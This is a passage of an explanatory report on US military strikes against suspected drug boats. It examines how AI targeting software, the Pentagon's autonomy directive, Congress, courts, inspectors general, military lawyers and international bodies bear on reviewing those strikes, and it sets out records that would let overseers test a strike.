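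Extending the directive to ranking software would help if it brought more testing and senior review, but it would do little to correct a category that wrongly counts people as combatants. Officers who use weapons covered by the directive must already follow the law of war, but in the boat campaign they follow the Justice Department's interpretation of it. An officer could exercise an appropriate level of judgement by spending an hour deciding whether a man is an affiliate, without ever asking whether affiliates are lawful targets.

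The directive is also Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it. In the January memo, Hegseth told his chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, but its existence makes OpenAI's reliance on Pentagon weapons policy look less secure. The same memo launched a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon is expanding its use of the kind of software its autonomy rules cover least.

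### Legislation and the UN talks

Congress uses the same definition of an autonomous weapon in some of its own requirements. Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements do not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer. The House bill that Axios described would cover such programs and require a source other than AI. However, an informant who said that a boat's crew worked for a smuggler could satisfy that requirement.

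States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Many countries support a ban, but *Warfare* lists Israel, Russia, Britain, the United States and South Korea among those that have not joined them. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would cover a sentry gun but not Lavender, because an officer approved each name, however briefly.

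There are good reasons for a narrow definition. Governments have struggled to agree even about weapons that fire by themselves, and they would find it harder to agree about every database and mapping program an army uses. A broad ban could also prohibit software that warns officers about civilians near a target. But under the narrow definition, a state can easily avoid the rules by having someone briefly approve whatever the machine selects.

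The UN General Assembly opened a wider discussion in December 2024 with a non-binding resolution on AI in the military domain, which is broad enough to include decision-support software. Any binding rules that eventually follow will probably require armed forces to use such software in line with the law of war. A government that regards every deckhand on a smuggling boat as an enemy fighter could agree to those rules and continue its strikes, because it would consider the strikes lawful.

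## What Congress, courts and inspectors can examine

Executive branch lawyers decided that the boat strikes were lawful. Congress, courts, inspectors general, foreign governments and international bodies can question that decision, but they differ greatly in what they can see and whether they can stop a strike.

### Congress and the 60-day limit

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. In 1973, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution. A president who sends American forces into "hostilities" without approval must notify Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days if the forces need them to withdraw safely. President Trump sent his notice about the first boat strike on 4 September 2025, so Isacson and Walsh put the deadline at 3 November,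 but the strikes continued after that date.

Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told members of Congress that the limit did not apply because the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official told the Washington Post that "hostilities" means putting American service members in harm's way, and a speedboat's crew poses little danger to a drone. The office's secret opinion also reportedly argues that the strikes are not prolonged. That was arguable in 2025, but by early December 2026 the campaign had lasted more than 450 days.

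The Obama administration made a similar argument in 2011, when its air operations in Libya passed 60 days. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operations were not hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk. But he also stressed that those forces were supporting a NATO operation with a United Nations mandate. The boat strikes are an American campaign with no such mandate.

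The government also says that it is in an armed conflict with the groups it is attacking. This can be consistent with its claim that the attacks are not "hostilities" if "armed conflict" depends on how intense the violence is and "hostilities" depends on how much danger Americans face. A state that bombed a well-organised militia for a year from beyond the range of the militia's weapons would then be in an armed conflict but not in hostilities. The history of the War Powers Resolution counts against this reading. Congress did not define "hostilities", but a House committee explained in 1973 that the drafters had chosen the word over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader. If every armed conflict that American forces fight also involves hostilities, the government cannot maintain both claims.

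The combination is even harder to defend because the cartels have not fought American forces and drug overdoses are not armed violence, so much of the required intensity would have to come from the American strikes. Officials would then be treating the same strikes as violent enough to create a war but too minor to need a vote in Congress. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, called this "a wild claim of executive authority". If a vote is needed only when Americans are in danger, a president could indefinitely bomb people who cannot shoot back.

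Congress has voted on the strikes without stopping them. On 8 October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution from Tim Kaine and Adam Schiff by 48 votes to 51, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels*. The House rejected another on 17 December, almost entirely along party lines. Even a successful vote might not have stopped the strikes, because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. The 1973 law also provides for a concurrent resolution, which he cannot veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision on a similar device makes it doubtful that one would bind him.

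On 19 November 2026, the Senate rejected a concurrent resolution of this kind on the war with Iran, again by 48 to 51, as Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports. Three Republicans supported it and one Democrat opposed it. Members who lose such votes cannot expect much help from judges. When members of Congress sued over the bombing of Kosovo in 1999, an appeals court dismissed the case because Congress had its own ways to stop a war.

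Congress could also refuse to pay for the strikes, but a ban on spending would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Southern Command had committed $820.9 million to the campaign by the end of June 2026.

Members of Congress can see more than the public can. Representative Jason Crow, who has read the Justice Department's opinion, called it "a pretty farcical analysis", and Schiff said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything". Neither can publish it. Kaine knows the military's three criteria for striking a boat but is not allowed to disclose them. Despite this access, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in May 2026 that the administration had not explained the operation's long-term objectives. Members' access is useful because much of what the public knows about the targeting comes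 from them, but it does not let them stop a strike or show voters the documents that might change a vote.

### Why earlier lawsuits over targeted killing failed

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, a preacher in Yemen. Judge John Bates dismissed the case on two main grounds.

The first was standing, which requires a person who sues to have an injury of his own or a good reason to act for someone else. Bates reasoned that Anwar could come forward peacefully and go to court himself, so his father could not sue for him. That would have been hard for a man who believed that the CIA was trying to kill him. The second was the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some decisions to elected officials. Bates thought a court could not assess how dangerous Anwar was or whether the military should attack him abroad.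 He acknowledged that it was "somewhat unsettling" that a president's decision to kill a citizen could escape review.

After drone strikes killed Anwar and, two weeks later, his 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, the family sued senior officials for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the government's political question argument and found it plausible that officials had violated Anwar's right to due process. But no statute provided damages for such a violation, and she would not create a remedy in a matter of war and national security. Neither she nor the judge in the family's earlier suit, filed before the killings, ruled on whether the killings were lawful.

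A federal appeals court also rejected a suit by two Yemeni families over a 2012 strike that killed a local policeman and a preacher who had spoken against al-Qaeda. It held in 2017 that the case raised a political question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but in a separate opinion she called congressional oversight of drone strikes "a joke".

Secrecy can defeat a case that gets past these obstacles. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET scored as a likely courier, sued alongside Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporter who said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria. Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018 but let Kareem's proceed. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence that would harm national security, and she dismissed Kareem's claim too. In 2021 an appeals court threw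 the case out for lack of standing because Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him, though the government had withheld the records most likely to settle that question.

### The suits over the boats

The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, the Trinidadians who died on 14 October 2025, have a stronger case in some respects. They have lost relatives, and because Trump announced the strike himself, they do not need to prove who fired. Their suit, *Burnley v. United States*, also relies on statutes that already provide a remedy, so the judge would not need to invent a right to damages, as Collyer would have had to. According to Isacson and Walsh, the Death on the High Seas Act covers wrongful deaths at sea, and the Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners sue over violations of international law such as extrajudicial killing. The Suits in Admiralty Act waives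 the government's usual immunity.

The government can still invoke the exception for policy decisions that most federal appeals courts have read into the Suits in Admiralty Act, though an official generally has no discretion to break the law. It can also raise the political question doctrine and claim that its evidence is secret. The administration already maintains that judges cannot review its finding that an armed conflict exists.

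A judge could decide whether the United States is at war with a drug gang without second-guessing a commander's choice of boat. The Supreme Court made a similar decision in 2006, when it ruled on what kind of armed conflict the country was in with al-Qaeda because it had to know what sort of trial a prisoner should get. If there is no war, the government could not justify killing the two men by calling them enemy fighters, so the families may not need any secret files about the men.

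Other groups are suing for documents. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the Justice Department's opinion in October 2025 and then sued, but the opinion was still secret in July 2026. In 2014 an appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of its legal memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, partly because officials had already explained the reasoning in public. That precedent may help less with the boat opinion, because officials have described it mostly anonymously. American Oversight, a watchdog group, is suing for records of an order to "kill everybody" that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allegedly gave before the first strike.

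Criminal prosecution looks unlikely for now. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts, and anyone below the president can cite the Justice Department's opinion. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, argues that the opinion would not protect a general who knew, or should have known, that its factual claims were false. If a prosecutor tested that argument, the case could depend on what each officer had seen before a strike. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that some junior officers had asked military lawyers for written approval before taking part.

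### What the inspectors general have reported

Federal law requires inspectors general to report every quarter on overseas military operations that last more than 60 days. The Pentagon's inspector general leads this work for the boat campaign. The Department of War OIG's *Operation Southern Spear (OSS)* (2026) announced the first report on 20 May 2026, and two more had followed by November.

These reports have given the public details that the military had not announced, but much of the information comes from the people under review. The inspectors' second report counts 56 deaths from April to June, a figure taken from the Pentagon's public statements. The inspectors said that, outside formal audits and evaluations, they had not verified what agencies told them. Southern Command said it could not publicly release its measures of success, and even the operation's mission statement is secret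 (Slayton, 2026, *Death toll from US strikes on suspected drug boats passes 200*). Officials have claimed that the strikes cut maritime drug trafficking by up to 98 per cent, according to The Center Square. Outsiders can't check that figure without the measures Southern Command is withholding.

Some of the reported numbers do not agree. Southern Command said it had committed $173.9 million to the campaign in the spring quarter, while the Pentagon's comptroller gave $211.4 million. The periods covered by the two figures end six days apart, which might explain part of the gap. Bureaucracy Times found that the third report gives the number of vessels American forces boarded between July and September as nine in its summary and eight in its detailed section. Differences like these are common in government accounts and need not mean that anyone is hiding something, but they show why someone should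 audit the figures.

Even the known number of survivors depends on what Southern Command reports. The Coast Guard searched for people after ten strikes between October 2025 and June 2026 and found one person alive and two dead. It did not search after any of the four strikes in the following quarter. A Coast Guard spokesperson told Bureaucracy Times that the service relies on Southern Command to notify it of survivors and had received no such notice. The lack of notice does not establish that everyone died in the explosions.

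The inspectors had completed no oversight projects on the campaign by 30 June. Of the four under way, one is an audit of airfield runways and another concerns a State Department programme in Mexico. The two more relevant projects are the review of Southern Command's targeting cycle and an evaluation of how Southern Command and its contractors process surveillance data and pass it on. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the inspector general started the targeting review on his own initiative. If the inspectors ask whether analysts relied on software such as Maven, the surveillance evaluation is more likely to establish the answer, because such software would be used at that stage.

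Inspectors general also have limited independence. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's previous one in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. By law, the defence secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans if he explains why to Congress. The quarterly reports will end after the first fiscal year in which Congress provides less than $100 million for the operation. The boat campaign's costs fell from $527 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $173.9 million in the second. If the strikes became cheap enough, Southern Command could keep killing people after the reports ended.

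Inspectors also need other offices to keep records. An earlier inspector general's report found that the Pentagon had stopped funding its platform for data on civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026).

### Legal advice inside the military

Military lawyers can object before a strike, which courts and inspectors can almost never do. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying such lawyers should not act as "roadblocks" when a president gives an order. Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee warned that other lawyers would conclude their jobs depended on loyalty.

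The same month, Trump issued an order that makes his and the attorney general's opinions on the law "controlling on all employees" in their official work. Something like this is defensible, since a government cannot function if every department follows its own reading of a statute. Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel already bound agencies by long custom. Federal law still forbids Defense Department staff from interfering with independent advice by the services' top lawyers. A military lawyer can therefore tell a commander that he thinks the boat opinion is wrong, but the commander has to treat the opinion as correct.

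Few lawyers seem to have shaped the government's position. Press accounts that Isacson and Walsh cite describe a restricted group that met on 21 July 2025, six weeks before the first strike. It had two career civilian lawyers, two military lawyers and four political appointees. More senior officials overruled Colonel Paul Meagher, the Southern Command lawyer. The command's chief, Admiral Alvin Holsey, announced his retirement that October after about a year in a post that usually lasts three. Anonymous officials said he had been uneasy about the strikes, but the Pentagon denied that he had been.

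Officials respond that lawyers vetted the strikes. The Pentagon says the campaign complies with American and international law and that it has sent Congress the required notices. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI* quotes Southern Command as saying that its targeting decisions go through "established joint review processes".

Lawyers probably did review the strikes. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before ordering the attack that killed two shipwrecked men. But because the lawyers must all accept the same opinion on whether there is a war, many approvals are no better evidence on that question than one. The legal review would be better evidence if the government could identify a boat that lawyers had refused to let it strike.

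Officers who still object have little reason to do so openly. General Eric Widmar, the Joint Chiefs' top lawyer, reportedly advised their chairman in November 2025 that officers who receive an illegal order should ask to retire rather than resign in protest. An officer who follows that advice leaves no record of the objection for an inspector or a court to find.

### Allies and international bodies

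America's allies can withhold intelligence. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have restricted their help, and the head of the French police's anti-narcotics service said no European country would send intelligence that could lead to a strike on a boat. In November 2025, Colombia's president ordered his military intelligence agencies to stop dealing with their American counterparts, but a day later he allowed exchanges that seemed unlikely to contribute to abuses.

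These governments cannot easily check where their information goes. Nineteen countries post liaison officers to the American-led task force in Florida that tracks drug boats for crews to board. General Francis Donovan commands both that task force and the one that carries out the strikes. Isacson and Walsh infer that some barrier separates the two, but its details are secret. There is no public evidence that withholding intelligence has prevented a strike.

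Two United Nations officials have been blunter than most governments, though neither can compel the United States to act. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that nobody on the boats appeared to pose an imminent threat to life and called on the United States to stop. Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on counter-terrorism and human rights, wrote in March 2026 that organised crime rarely qualifies as terrorism because it usually has no political motive.

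The family of the Colombian fisherman Alejandro Carranza filed a complaint in December 2025 with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints against states in the Americas. The Commission held a hearing on the strikes on 13 March 2026. The ACLU asked it to investigate who had died, request the secret legal opinion and appoint independent experts. Carl Anderson, a State Department lawyer, replied that the Commission had no jurisdiction because the law of armed conflict governs the strikes. He also pointed out that the United States was still the Commission's largest voluntary funder.

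The law of armed conflict applies only if there is an armed conflict. Anderson's argument assumes there is one, but that is the main question in dispute. The Commission also rejected a similar American argument in 1999, in a case about prisoners whom American forces had held in Grenada. The Commission cannot enforce its findings, but it could collect testimony from relatives now, while witnesses still remember what happened.

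Foreign courts might use that testimony. Some of the countries whose citizens died can prosecute people who kill their nationals abroad, and prosecutors there could wait until Trump has left office. The International Criminal Court's options are more limited because the United States is not a member and the strikes took place in international waters. The court would probably need to show that a boat was registered in a member state, and small smuggling boats may not be registered anywhere.

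### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes a harder problem for overseers in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies make decisions in secret, and many AI systems are opaque even to the people who use them. When an agency uses such a system for secret work, an overseer has to understand both the decision and the software that contributed to it.

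Suppose a secret legal opinion allows strikes on affiliates of a gang, and a program scores a man 83 out of 100 as an affiliate. A senator examining the case would need both the opinion and the program. She could learn what "affiliate" meant from the opinion, but not why the man scored 83. The program might let her discover that phone calls to a smuggler had raised his score, but not whether the lawyers thought such calls were enough. She would also have to ask whether the lawyers were right.

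Opaque software also makes secret programmes harder to oversee. In an ordinary secret programme, an official can explain to a congressional committee behind closed doors why he chose a target. An officer who relied on a software score may know only that the score was high, so he can tell the committee nothing more.

Investigators can retest a program's assessment in a way they can't retest an analyst's, because an engineer can run the same version of the program on the same data. She could also remove one phone call from the data and see whether a man's score fell below the threshold. This works only if the military has kept the program, the data and the score.

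The boat campaign certainly involves secret law, but Southern Command will not say whether it used AI, so the public does not know whether there is any software to examine.

### Records that would let an overseer test a strike

Five kinds of record would let an overseer test a particular strike, whether or not software contributed to it.

| Record | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|
| The written criteria for affiliation in force that day | Whether the category includes people whom the law protects, and whether it has widened over time |
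| The name and version of any software, with its score and threshold | Whether software influenced the choice, and whether officers had lowered the threshold |
| The evidence and warnings shown to each reviewer | Whether a reviewer could have noticed a mistake |
| The time each reviewer spent and the decision each made | Whether anyone had time to question the target, and how often people refused one |
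| The later identification of the dead | Whether the judgement made before the strike was right |

The first record matters most for errors of category, because a lawyer can judge a definition without knowing anything about a particular boat. The other four mainly help to find errors of fact. With a log of software versions and outputs, for example, the military would have known whether AI had helped select the target of the 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq.

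Identifying the dead is the hardest part at sea. The military could photograph and collect wreckage, recover bodies where possible and ask governments in the region about missing people. Journalists have identified some of the dead without access to the government's intelligence, so the military should be able to do better. It could then compare the names with what analysts believed before each strike.

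An overseer could examine a random sample of files instead of every one. If about 16 of the 81 destroyed vessels had no contraband on board, as the Coast Guard's record would suggest, a random sample of ten files would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one for such a vessel. The overseer would still need good enough evidence in that file to recognise that the vessel had carried no contraband.

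### The objections to disclosure

The most serious official objection is that disclosure would help traffickers avoid detection. A file might reveal a sensor's range, which phones the National Security Agency can intercept or who informed on a crew, and an informant could be killed. These are good reasons to keep such details from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from inspectors, judges and members of Congress with security clearances. Some of those people might leak, though Congress already receives secrets about covert operations despite that risk.

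This objection is much weaker for the legal definitions. If the government published a rule that hired deckhands count as affiliates, smugglers would learn nothing about how to hide a boat. A criterion that named a particular route or speed could help them, but the government could black it out. It did this with the al-Awlaki memo in 2014, releasing the legal reasoning but withholding most of the intelligence.

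Officials could also object that keeping records slows operations. That might be a fair objection from a team facing a thousand targets in a day, although software can automatically record its own version, scores and viewing times. The objection is weak for strikes on boats, which the military carries out far less often.

Detailed records might also make officers more cautious about what they write, because a prosecutor could one day read it, and some would probably leave their doubts out of the file. Automatic logs would reduce that problem, since an officer cannot edit a record of which images he opened. Honest records would also protect careful officers, especially if a later government decided that the Justice Department's opinion was wrong.

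The government has published this kind of information before. In 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish annual figures on strikes outside war zones and the civilians they killed. Trump revoked the requirement in 2019, and his administration called it superfluous because Congress had already passed a law requiring a report on civilian casualties. Turse found that the Pentagon's latest report under that law lists no civilian deaths from the boat strikes. Readers cannot check that without knowing whom the Pentagon counts as a civilian.

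Keeping the list of designated groups secret is especially hard to justify. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the strikes as a way to deter smugglers, and Southern Command says everyone it killed was affiliated with a group on the list. A fisherman offered $500 for a trip cannot avoid working for one of those groups if the government will not tell him which they are.
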